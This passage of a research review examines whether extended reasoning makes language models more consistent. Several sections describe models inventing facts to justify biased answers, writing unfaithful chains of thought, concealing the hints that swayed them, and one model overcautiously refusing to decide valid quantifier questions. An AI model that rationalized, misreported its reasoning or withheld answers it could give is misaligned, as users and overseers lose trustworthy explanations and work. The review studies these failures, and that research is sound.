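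On obscure factual questions, however, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B were both right about 1% of the time, but Llama gave conflicting results on 4% of sets and Qwen on 47%. Much of this difference comes from abstention, so it is weaker evidence against the accuracy view than it seems. Llama declined to answer about 95% of the questions in one subset, which made it very consistent. Qwen was so rarely right that most of its conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and a refusal, which are inconsistent responses to the same question but do not contradict each other.

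Models that repeat the same errors are harder to reconcile with this view. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on medical questions using several prompt styles. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency scores, 0.845–0.888, and the lowest accuracy, 33.0–43.5%, while Llama 3.2 was less consistent but usually more accurate. The paper concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, but a few small models are too little evidence for that. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that accuracy and consistency across paraphrases had a correlation of −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger ones. Weak models can be consistent by repeating the same wrong answers, which strong models have less opportunity to do because they make fewer errors.

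*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts and measured how often they gave every symbol on a uniform chart the same label. Gemini in its Fast mode did so 96% of the time but was only 43.0% accurate, so something other than accuracy, perhaps a bias toward one direction, was producing the agreement.

These counterexamples show that accuracy alone does not determine consistency, but they mostly come from weak models or from models that share a bias across versions. Most also compare different models, while the question here is whether turning on extended reasoning in one model changes consistency by more than the change in accuracy implies.

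### What to expect from thinking

If the accuracy view is right, thinking should reduce contradictions but leave their ratio to the baseline roughly unchanged. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% on both a set of questions and their negations, and its contradictions fall from 32% to 9.5%. The ratio is 1 in both cases, and the gain in accuracy explains the whole improvement. If contradictions fell to 3% instead, the ratio would be about 0.3, and when the model got a question wrong, it would mostly get the negation wrong too. One would expect this if thinking made a model apply "not" correctly even to facts it had wrong.

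A lower ratio would not be conclusive, though. With thinking, a model might always get right the questions it used to get right only sometimes, but still always get the hardest ones wrong. Its errors would then coincide more often because only the hardest questions were left.

The view also implies that consistency should fall if thinking makes a reasonably accurate model less accurate. Thinking should not improve consistency on questions with no correct answer, since there is no accuracy to gain. It also should not make the model more likely to repeat its wrong answers when someone rewords the question.

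## The view that thinking defends an answer already chosen

Both previous views assume that a model uses its chain of thought to reach an answer. On the third view, the chain is often a rationalization and therefore unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Rationalization would explain how a model can reason at length and still contradict itself. A model that leans towards Yes on a certain kind of question would answer Yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and give a reason each time. More thinking would make the reasons longer without removing the contradiction.

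Much of the evidence comes from experiments with planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, for example by hinting at one in the prompt. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They almost never mentioned the hint, although it often changed their answers. These experiments show that models can rationalize, but they provide little evidence of how often models do so when nobody is trying to mislead them.

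Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, looked for rationalization in models' reasoning about ordinary questions. Two experts labeled nearly 1,200 chains from four models and judged about a third unfaithful. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful chains as rationalizations. But the experts could judge only from the text, and a chain can look like a rationalization without being one. Contradictions are easier to verify, so the test of reversed comparisons by Arcuschin and colleagues has become the best-known evidence for this view.

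### The test of reversed comparisons

The 4,834 pairs cover 29 sets of facts, such as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the locations of towns. Arcuschin and colleagues chose fairly obscure subjects to make the questions harder. They asked each question ten times, telling the model to think step by step before answering. They count 15 frontier models, but three of these are Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different thinking settings. As a baseline, they also tested the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

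A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. If every response is a Yes or a No, at least 15 of the 20 must be the same.
- Over all the questions of that kind, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers deviate from an even split between Yes and No by at least 5%.
- The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against this bias.

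This test is much stricter than counting contradictions. A model that guessed at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs in any one run, but almost none of them would qualify, because its guesses would have no overall bias. If a model had a fact backwards, it would get both questions wrong, and that pair would not qualify either. The test picks out stable contradictions that follow an overall bias towards Yes or No. Varying the first two thresholds changed the rates but not the ranking of the models.

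Gemini 2.5 Flash used different arguments to justify contradictory answers about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it compared their latitudes, about 23° north and 24° south, and correctly answered No. The same comparison would have given Yes for the reverse question, but many of its chains instead included the argument that the two places are on different continents and too far apart for "south of" to mean anything, and again concluded No. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but the objection about continents applies equally to both questions, and the model used it only where it led to No. Arcuschin and colleagues call this switching arguments.

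Models also alter the facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and then whether the reverse was true. It put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages both times. For the first question, seven of its ten reasoning chains gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages, and for the second, all ten gave it about 600. The answer Yes follows logically from the page counts in both cases.

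In some pairs, the model's reasoning is the same for both questions, but it fails to reverse its final Yes or No. Arcuschin and colleagues call this answer flipping and rightly count it as unfaithful, since the reasoning does not lead to the answer. But it is hardly a rationalization, because the reasoning supports the opposite answer.

### What changed when thinking was on

| Model | Thinking | Unfaithful pairs | 95% confidence interval |
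|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54% | 5.85–7.24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, 64,000 tokens | 0.25% | 0.12–0.39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On, 1,024 tokens | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
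| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | No | 0.45% | 0.29–0.65% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |

The best-known evidence for rationalization also shows a large improvement with thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 89 unfaithful pairs with thinking off and two with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Comparisons between different models are less clear. DeepSeek R1 did better than DeepSeek V3, but GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, matched R1. A model listed as "Qwen 32B" scored 4.50%, and a later check in the paper suggests it is QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason.

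Some of Claude's improvement may come from declining to answer, since a model that declines a question cannot contradict itself on it. With the 1,024-token budget, Claude gave no clear answer at least once in ten tries on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose from two to 12. Arcuschin and colleagues read the responses and found questions that Claude had declined for lack of information at the smaller budget but answered at the larger one with invented reasons for Yes or No. Claude had given at least one non-answer at the smaller budget on about 80% of the pairs that were unfaithful at the larger one. Because Claude seldom declined with 64,000 tokens, the fall from 1.84% to 0.25%, still a reduction of 86%, is probably a better estimate of how much thinking improved its consistency.

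In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented release dates for the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*. Without thinking, it said it did not know when the film came out. With thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013 across five attempts. The researchers then asked it to compare the film with *Taal*, which it correctly dated to 1999. It answered Yes in all 25 runs when asked if *Taal* was the later film, and in 23 of 25 when asked if *Puratchikkaaran* was, changing the date of *Puratchikkaaran* to fit the answer. It expressed doubt about the dates in 32% of its chains but never in its final responses, an early sign that longer chains can make a model more confident in false recollections.

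Thinking mostly removed answer flipping. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model sort the unfaithful pairs by pattern, and a pair could show more than one. With thinking off, 93.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs showed answer flipping, 14.3% altered facts and 7.9% switched arguments. These percentages appear to cover the 63 pairs that still qualified when the researchers collected 100 responses per question, which would mean about 59 pairs had flipped answers and nine had altered facts. With 64,000 tokens of thinking, five pairs had flipped answers and seven had altered facts. So thinking nearly eliminated the cases where Claude failed to report its own conclusion, but it may have done little about altered facts, which look much more like rationalization.

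The numbers are small, and the sorting is imprecise. Human readers gave the same label to only about half of the pairs that the sorting model labeled as flips, although they missed some real flips. The model was better at detecting altered facts. It found 96% of the cases that humans had marked, so it probably missed few among Claude's pairs.

The sorting also casts doubt on a comparison that Arcuschin and colleagues use against the accuracy view. They compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, whose rates of 0.45% and 1.84% differ by 67 pairs. The older model had about 11 pairs with altered facts, slightly more than the newer one, so the gap between them is mostly answer flipping. Even if the newer model had got one question completely wrong in each of the 67 pairs, correcting those questions would raise its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so two models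 can be broadly similar in accuracy and still differ this much. By the same calculation, an accuracy gain of 0.9 points or less could account for the whole drop from 89 pairs to two.

Across all models, the length of a model's responses to a question had almost no correlation (0.009) with whether the question belonged to an unfaithful pair. However, this figure pools models that write very different amounts. Within 12 of the 16 models and settings, the correlation was positive, reaching 0.31 for the two Llama models. Models may write more when a question is difficult, so these correlations cannot show what effect making a model think longer about the same question would have.

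Ambiguous questions could account for many of the contradictions that remain with thinking on. Two annotators judged 2.0% and 1.5% of a sample of the final pairs to be ambiguous, which is far below GPT-4o-mini's rate of unfaithful pairs but well above Claude's rate with thinking. With its 64,000-token budget, Claude usually said both that Mérida is smaller in area than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad is smaller than Mérida. Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 27 square kilometers, and English Wikipedia gives it as 59. Claude's choice of boundary is still suspicious because it depended on the order of the names, but a person might have trouble with that pair too.

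Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar benefit from thinking in a separate test on university-level competition mathematics. They looked for correct answers that rested on a plainly illogical step the model never acknowledged. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers, claimed a "careful examination" and concluded that no solution existed for any exponent above one. The answer was right, but the model had not proved it. Such shortcuts appeared in 18.8% of its correct solutions with thinking off and 4.4% with thinking on. The thinking models from DeepSeek and Alibaba also had lower rates than their non-thinking counterparts. Claude and DeepSeek R1 were apparently able to spot illogical steps, since both did so when Arcuschin and colleagues showed them their own solutions in a new conversation.

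### Did the bias choose the answer or the facts?

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the contradictions. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from those facts. For example, asking whether a film came out "later" could lead the model to recall a later date. The wording would then affect the answer through the reasoning, and the model would not have chosen the answer in advance.

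The researchers give two reasons for favoring rationalization. One is that the errors are systematic. On many kinds of question, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini gave far more Yes answers than No answers, or the reverse, even though half of the correct answers were Yes. Models also often gave the right fact for one question and a wrong one for its reverse, which the researchers take as a sign of "motivated fact selection". But a wording that influences recall would produce the same systematic errors.

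Switched arguments without altered facts are harder to explain by recall, because the model had the same information both times and used it differently. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed this pattern. However, human readers and the sorting model agreed poorly on what counted as switching arguments, so the 18% figure is uncertain. A median of 52% of pairs showed altered facts alone, which fits either explanation.

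Their second reason comes from probes, which are simple formulas trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. For each kind of question, they trained probes to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B would answer Yes, using its activity while it processed the prompt. When tested on facts not used in training, the best probe explained about 67% of the variation, so the bias was partly present before the model started writing.

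This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the probe predicted the average answer for a kind of question, not the answer to any particular question. It was also the best of many probes the researchers tried at different layers and positions, and they studied only one model this way. The probe read the model's activity at a colon, and the only colon in the published prompt comes after the topic ("about historical figures:") and before the question. If that is the colon they mean, the model cannot have chosen an answer yet, because it had not reached the question. The probe's success would then show that some topics get more Yes answers than others, which is compatible with either explanation.

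Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, provide better evidence about individual answers. They tested five small 2024 models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks that each had two possible answers. They used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activity at the last token before the chain of thought. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behavior, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

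Chains of thought also helped most on deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, while its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed. These models seem to work out much of the answer in the chain when a question calls for logic, but they often have an answer before they start when it calls for recall or judgment.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the activity they had found influences the answer. When they pushed it towards the opposite answer while the model was writing, the model often switched to that answer. Pushes of the same size in unrelated directions had less effect. To support its new answer, the model sometimes invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Both errors resemble patterns in the reversed comparisons.

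But the researchers kept pushing the model toward an answer at every token of its reasoning and response. This shows that constant pressure can make a model invent facts, but not quite that a choice made beforehand normally does. In a reasoning model, pushing in either kind of direction rarely changed the answer. An early choice can also be reversed. When the researchers replaced correct chains of reasoning about anachronisms with misleading ones, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

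### Confirmation bias

A prior leaning does not have to settle the answer completely. It can also influence which considerations a model writes down, much as people with confirmation bias look for support for what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate two ways in which this could happen. If Q is the question, B the model's prior belief, R its chain and A its answer, then

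P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) · P(A | Q, R, B).

The first factor is the probability of writing a particular chain, and the second is the probability of giving a particular answer after it. Belief (B) can affect either. Nobody can observe B, so Wan and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities the model gives to the answer choices when it answers without a chain. The more those probabilities are concentrated on one choice, the stronger the belief.

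The study tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason at length, and analyzed Mistral 7B most closely, on commonsense questions. When Mistral strongly favored an answer before reasoning, its chains of thought were shorter, focused on explaining that answer, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. They were also more likely to support the answer it would have given without a chain. When the model was confidently wrong, writing a chain seldom corrected the answer. In most of these errors, the chain led to the wrong answer and the model followed it.

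A model that is confident in a correct answer should keep it, so only the cases where a model was confident and wrong suggest a bias, and even that evidence is correlational. Still, the size of the benefit from chains of thought fits this interpretation. Chains raised accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points on algebra problems, where the models had little basis for an answer before working through the steps, but Mistral 7B did slightly worse with them on common-sense questions.

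Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, test newer models, including GPT-5.1, on whether they change their minds. They give a model general rules about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that it cannot rely on memory, and then reveal further facts one at a time. The correct conclusion changes when a new fact creates an exception. They measure bias as

accuracy when a new fact supports the model's current answer − accuracy when it defeats that answer.

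Nearly all of the nine models did worse when they had to give up their answer. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but then failed to revise the conclusion, which is a contradiction within one conversation. Sadhu and colleagues also report that thinking mode suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. This is closer to a same-weights comparison than anything in Wan and colleagues' work, and it suggests that findings from short chains in small models may not apply to long chains.

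### When a defended answer is still consistent

Rationalization does not always cause contradictions. It depends on whether whatever determines the answer favours the same claim in every version of the question. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may defend Sydney however the question is worded, but a model biased towards the word "Yes" gives contradictory answers to "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?"

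This makes the view harder to test than the other two. If a bias comes from the form of the question, a model that thinks should still contradict itself when questions are reversed or negated, and should give an argument for each answer. If the bias comes from a false belief, the model should keep giving the same wrong answer to paraphrases, perhaps more reliably than it would without thinking. On questions without a correct answer, such as moral judgments, the justification should change along with the verdict. Cox and colleagues' results suggest that these effects should be weakest on pure logic problems, where the models relied most on their chain of thought.

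The reversed-comparison results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Searches of recent preprints found no rerun of that test on models released in 2026. The closest newer work is *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which changes details of a prompt to find out what really influences a model. It reports many more unfaithful chains from a reasoning model without planted cues, but these are misleading explanations of single answers and do not show how often the model contradicts itself.

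A model can contradict itself less often even as its chain of thought reflects less accurately how it reached its answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites findings that reasoning models disclose their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases, and that rewarding correct answers alone made chains 10–14 points less faithful while accuracy held steady. Arcuschin and colleagues, who judge faithfulness by whether a model's answers conflict, found thinking models more faithful.

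## Does thinking fix negation and other logical rewrites?

If a chain of thought works through the logic of a question, thinking should help most when the question contains extra negations or a contrapositive. Gu and Chen tested this most directly by running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on the same questions with reasoning effort set to none and to high. High effort removed most of GPT-5.4's failures on nested negation, but it made both models less reliable on questions about "all" and "some".

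### Results on the question families

Gu and Chen's test, CRTBench, has seven groups of 50 families. The groups cover propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws (which turn "not both" into "at least one is not"), quantifiers such as "all" and "some", multi-step inferences, nested negation, and conditional fallacies, such as concluding that it has rained because the ground is wet. Every family includes a double negation, a negation flip, and two other rewrites that vary by subject. Gu and Chen built the families from templates and checked them by hand, but did not measure how often independent checkers would agree.

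High effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, even though its accuracy on the base questions fell from 98.9% to 96.0%. GPT-5.4's family consistency stayed at 86.6% overall but changed greatly in four groups. It rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers. The other three groups did not change.

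The results by type of rewrite show where each model's answer fitted its answer to the base question:

| Rewrite | Families | GPT-5.4-mini, none | GPT-5.4-mini, high | GPT-5.4, none | GPT-5.4, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | 290 | 72.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Double negation | 350 | 84.6% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| Negation flip | 350 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 98.6% | 92.3% |
| Passive voice | 300 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
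| De Morgan | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifier rewrite | 60 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 78.3% |

Gu and Chen describe these figures as the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and the rewrite correctly. That cannot be right, because GPT-5.4 with high effort scores 95.4% on double negation but answered only 92.9% of the same 350 base questions correctly. The figures make sense if they count families in which the two answers are logically consistent, whether or not they are correct. On that reading, the table measures consistency better than family consistency does. GPT-5.4-mini's conflicts with its base answers fell from about 163 out of 1,400 to 88, while GPT-5.4's rose from 56 to 78.

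GPT-5.4-mini's results largely fit the view that thinking removes contradictions by working through the logic. The model improved most on contrapositives, followed by double negation. It did not improve on the passive voice or on the negation flip, which usually adds a single "not". It already handled those well without thinking, so it had less room to improve.

Without thinking, GPT-5.4 failed 25 nested-negation families, and high effort cut that to three. Most of the 25 failures probably came on the double negation, where the correct answer is Yes. The negation flip in these families is the triple negation, which puts three NOTs in front of "cats are mammals". Without thinking, GPT-5.4's answer to the negation flip conflicted with its base answer in only five families in the whole test, so the triple negation can explain at most five of the 25 failures. A model that leans towards No whenever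 a question contains many NOTs would get the triple negation right and the double negation wrong. If GPT-5.4 did this, it was not losing count of the NOTs, and thinking helped by making it work out the answer instead of relying on that association.

GPT-5.4's accuracy on the 250 quantifier questions fell from 98.0% without thinking to 52.4% with high effort. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" five times without thinking and 119 times with high effort, where it made no other mistakes. Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging. GPT-5.4-mini's score on quantifier rewrites also fell, by 20 points.

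Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt had almost no effect. This may be because the plain prompt also left room for reasoning, since it asked for the final answer on a new line and the model could write something before it.

The reasoning-trained o4-mini had the best family consistency, at 96.9%, and scored 90.0% on quantifier rewrites, so long reasoning does not always cause the collapse. But because o4-mini is a different model, we cannot tell from its scores how much thinking contributed.

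### Do these results refute the accuracy view?

GPT-5.4's family consistency, excluding quantifier families, rose from 85.7% to 97.7%, while its accuracy on the base questions stayed at 99.7%.

Base accuracy leaves out the four rewrites, which also count towards family consistency. GPT-5.4 got 299 of these 300 base questions right in both settings, so when a family failed, the cause was nearly always a wrong answer to a rewrite. Without thinking, 43 families failed, so at least 43 of the 1,500 answers were wrong and accuracy across all wordings was at most 97.1%. With high effort, seven families failed, so accuracy was at least 97.7%, even if every answer in those families was wrong. Accuracy therefore rose, and if errors were independent, an accuracy of only about 99.5% would produce the consistency that Gu and Chen observed.

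Thinking made GPT-5.4 better at applying "not" and "if", as expected under the first view. It didn't add facts, since the model could already identify cats as mammals. But a model can improve in this way on each question separately, without its answers becoming connected in any other way. When the base answer is right, any answer that contradicts it is wrong, so a test where almost all the base answers are right cannot distinguish the two views.

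The quantifier families do contain wrong base answers. With high effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations, 26 of the negation flips and 26 of the quantifier rewrites. The remaining five wrong answers must have been on contrapositives. If the wrong base answers came from consistently treating the premises as inconclusive, the model should have answered "Cannot be determined" to every rewrite of those questions too.

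These counts and the conflicts in the table show that, in the 24 families where GPT-5.4 got the base question wrong, its answer to the double negation was consistent with that error at least 23 times. Its answer to the negation flip was consistent only 12 to 15 times, when about 12 would be expected by chance, and its answer to the contrapositive at most five times. Here, thinking did not make the model apply the same mistaken judgment to a question and its negation. This favors the accuracy view, though the sample is small, the error is unusual, and the result depends on reading the table as a measure of agreement.

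### Thinking can change which logic a model uses

Some of GPT-5.4's wrong abstentions may come from a dispute about what "all" means. In Aristotle's logic, "All unicorns are hairy" implies that unicorns exist, so it follows that some unicorns are hairy. But in modern logic, "All unicorns are hairy" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't follow that some unicorns are hairy. Gu and Chen say that high effort made GPT-5.4 treat valid inferences involving "all" and "some" as undetermined. If some of those inferences went from "all" to "some", a model using modern logic would be right to abstain on those.

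Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, found that thinking pushes several Qwen3 models towards modern logic. Neither they nor Gu and Chen tested whether this shift explains the collapse. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that applied modern logic consistently would abstain on every equivalent version of a question or on none, but GPT-5.4 abstained on 38 of the double negations and only five of the contrapositives.

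Zang and colleagues tested models on 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese. The syllogisms cover the 24 forms that traditional logic accepts, 15 of which modern logic also accepts. Each form appears with 100 sets of terms that refer to real things and 100 in which the subject of the conclusion does not exist. A form counts as consistent only if the model gives the same verdict on all 100 syllogisms in a set, so the test measures consistency across subject matter.

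They score accuracy twice, once by each logic, but neither score is ideal. Their prompt asks the model whether the terms are empty and tells it to keep that in mind. If a model notes that dogs exist and then accepts a conclusion that depends on their existence, it is hard to call that a mistake. The 15 forms that both logics accept are a fairer test, and the two accuracy scores together determine how many of those a model accepted. For English syllogisms about things that exist, the results were:

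| Qwen3 model | Undisputed forms accepted, thinking off → on | Disputed forms accepted, off → on | Consistent forms out of 24, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 100% → 88% | 100% → 85% | 24 → 0 |
| 1.7B | 78% → 100% | 71% → 78% | 4 → 13 |
| 4B | 88% → 100% | 82% → 56% | 1 → 16 |
| 8B | 94% → 100% | 71% → 6% | 1 → 18 |
| 14B | 96% → 100% | 72% → 33% | 6 → 14 |
| 32B | 99% → 100% | 77% → 41% | 11 → 15 |
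| 30B-A3B | 100% → 93% | 4% → 25% | 18 → 4 |
| Next 80B-A3B | 100% → 99% | 1% → 2% | 17 → 12 |
| 235B-A22B | 100% → 100% | 0% → 6% | 21 → 15 |

The smallest model got a perfect consistency score without thinking because it accepted every syllogism. With thinking, the next five became more consistent and more accurate on the undisputed forms. Qwen3-32B with thinking accepted essentially all the undisputed syllogisms, so its remaining inconsistency came from the disputed ones, where it did not consistently follow either logic.

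The last three rows compare separately released Instruct and Thinking models, so training may account for the differences. Qwen3-30B-A3B got much worse. Zang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning sometimes brings back traditional reasoning in a model that is close to switching between the two logics. That would explain why the Thinking model accepted more of the disputed forms, but not why it rejected 7% of the undisputed ones, which traditional logic also accepts. The largest model's fall exaggerates the change, because one stray answer in 100 is enough to make a form inconsistent. Its Thinking version accepted only 54 of the 900 disputed syllogisms.

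In eight of the nine pairs, consistency moved in the same direction as accuracy on the undisputed forms, as the accuracy view predicts. The gains in consistency were less reliable in Chinese, where thinking made three of the six smaller models in the table more consistent on syllogisms about things that exist and three less consistent. Without thinking, Qwen3-14B was fairly consistent in Chinese because it accepted nearly everything. Thinking moved it partway towards modern logic, which left its verdicts mixed. A model can therefore become less consistent while moving from one defensible standard to another.

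Reasoning models also tend to follow formal logic in everyday arguments. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave models 200 arguments in which textbook logic and ordinary judgment sometimes differ. In textbook logic, which gives "if" a technical meaning, the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 implies that if 2 + 2 were 5, there would be a blue car outside. Most people would reject this kind of inference, but the four reasoning models almost never did. In several cases, non-reasoning models prompted to think step by step were closer to ordinary judgment. Some of these were built from the same base model as a reasoning model.

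Telling the reasoning models to judge by common sense helped only partly. Ozeki and colleagues measured agreement with ordinary judgment, so their results don't directly show whether a model's answers contradict each other. They do show a risk in grading logical rewrites. If thinking makes a model read "if" or "some" more strictly, its score will fall on a test graded by everyday usage and rise on one graded by textbook logic.

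### "Should" and "should not"

It is even less clear whether two wordings of an ethical question are equivalent. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, each in four wordings, and asked for a verdict on each wording 30 times. They report 39,975 valid decisions, but 2,190 of those came from three models that they then excluded for giving too many malformed responses.

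In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model must agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

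Elkins and Chun count agreeing with a positive proposal, or disagreeing with a negative one, as endorsing the robbery. If P(f) is the share of responses that endorse the action under wording f, their index is

max P(f) − min P(f).

A model that always endorses the robbery or always rejects it scores 0. A score of 1 means that the model always endorses the robbery under one wording and never under another.

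Elkins and Chun (2026) report pooled results for this dilemma from a second audit, of 16 models, in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. The commercial models from American companies agreed 40% of the time that he should rob the store, but 98% of the time they disagreed with the statement that he should not. Endorsement was 44% with the third wording and 0% with the fourth, so the group's index is 0.98.

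Random variation does not seem to be the main cause. When Elkins and Chun switched off randomness for three models on five dilemmas, the verdict still depended on the wording in 12 of the 15 cases.

The larger audit has two comparisons with and without thinking. The figures are averages over two dilemmas in each domain, and lower is more consistent:

| Domain | Grok 4.1 Fast, off | Grok 4.1 Fast, on | Kimi K2 Instruct | Kimi K2 Thinking |
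|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Medical | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Education | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Business | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| War | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Thinking halved Grok's average and improved five of its seven domains, but on war its verdicts went from completely stable to strongly dependent on the wording. Kimi improved in three domains, got worse in two and stayed the same in two. Kimi K2 Instruct and Kimi K2 Thinking are also separately released models, so their small average difference is weak evidence about thinking. Grok improved similarly in the 16-model audit, from 0.47 to 0.20, but the audit uses the same number of dilemmas and much the same method, so it adds little independent support.

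The index has a more basic problem. Rejecting "He should not rob the store" does not commit anyone to "He should rob the store", because he might be permitted to rob it without being obliged to. Someone who held that view would reject both sentences and get the worst possible score without contradicting themselves. The last two proposals are even harder to compare. Someone might reject "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store" because they want her to have the surgery.

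In their 16-model audit, Elkins and Chun accept that "should" and "should not" can both be false, and that the last two proposals change more than the negation. They had people interpret 198 responses. Only one response clearly described the action as permissible but not required, so cases where both are false probably explain little of the instability.

The readers found that, of 102 responses the index counted as endorsing an action, 39 did not endorse it, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed it. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that models supported the action in 34% of responses to "should", 26% of responses to "should not" and 42% of responses to the fourth wording. These averages can hide larger reversals on individual dilemmas, but they are much less extreme than the uncorrected figures.

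The prompt tells every model to think through the ethical considerations before deciding, but the required format puts the decision before the reasoning. A model with thinking off must therefore decide before it writes its argument, while a thinking model can reason first in its hidden chain. This makes the comparison closer to one between thinking and no thinking than the instruction suggests.

This order could also explain how thinking helps. If a model picks "disagree" and then writes an argument for agreeing, reasoning first might remove the mismatch without changing its view of the dilemma. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement on reversed comparisons came mostly from removing such mismatches. However, the readers found them in only two of the 12 commercial models, so this can explain Grok's improvement only if Grok is one of those two.

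### Recalling a rule without applying it elsewhere

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where thinking seems to make one kind of inconsistency more common. The researchers tested models on Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it would be absurd to assert. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud. They ran 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with thinking off and on.

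On a simple test, thinking made the models better at telling reading from asserting. When the speaker was reading a paradoxical sentence from a worksheet, the share of models' answers that said the sentence made sense rose by 53 percentage points with thinking and 40 without. When the setting was the same but the paradoxical sentence was not the one on the worksheet, that share should not have changed. It fell by 4 points with thinking and rose by 10 without.

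The researchers then tested whether each model's judgments as a speaker matched its judgments as a listener. As a speaker, the model was given a description of what someone knew and believed, and it selected the sentences that person could use. As a listener, it was given a sentence and inferred what the person who said it might know and believe. A model is consistent if, as a listener, it considers only people who could have said the sentence according to its judgments as a speaker.

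The models often failed this test. For example, as speakers, they said that someone who has evidence of rain but still believes it is dry would assert only that it is not raining, but as listeners, they accepted that the same person might have said, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Zheng and colleagues report that thinking made these mismatches more frequent.

Their explanation is that the models recall a rule about the paradox instead of working out what the speaker could say. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their chains of thought. A remembered rule can produce a sensible answer to one question that conflicts with the model's answer to another, because nothing in the chain requires the model to consider both. In the case of cats and mammals, by contrast, the question itself contains all the steps needed to answer a rewrite.

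### A test that would settle the point

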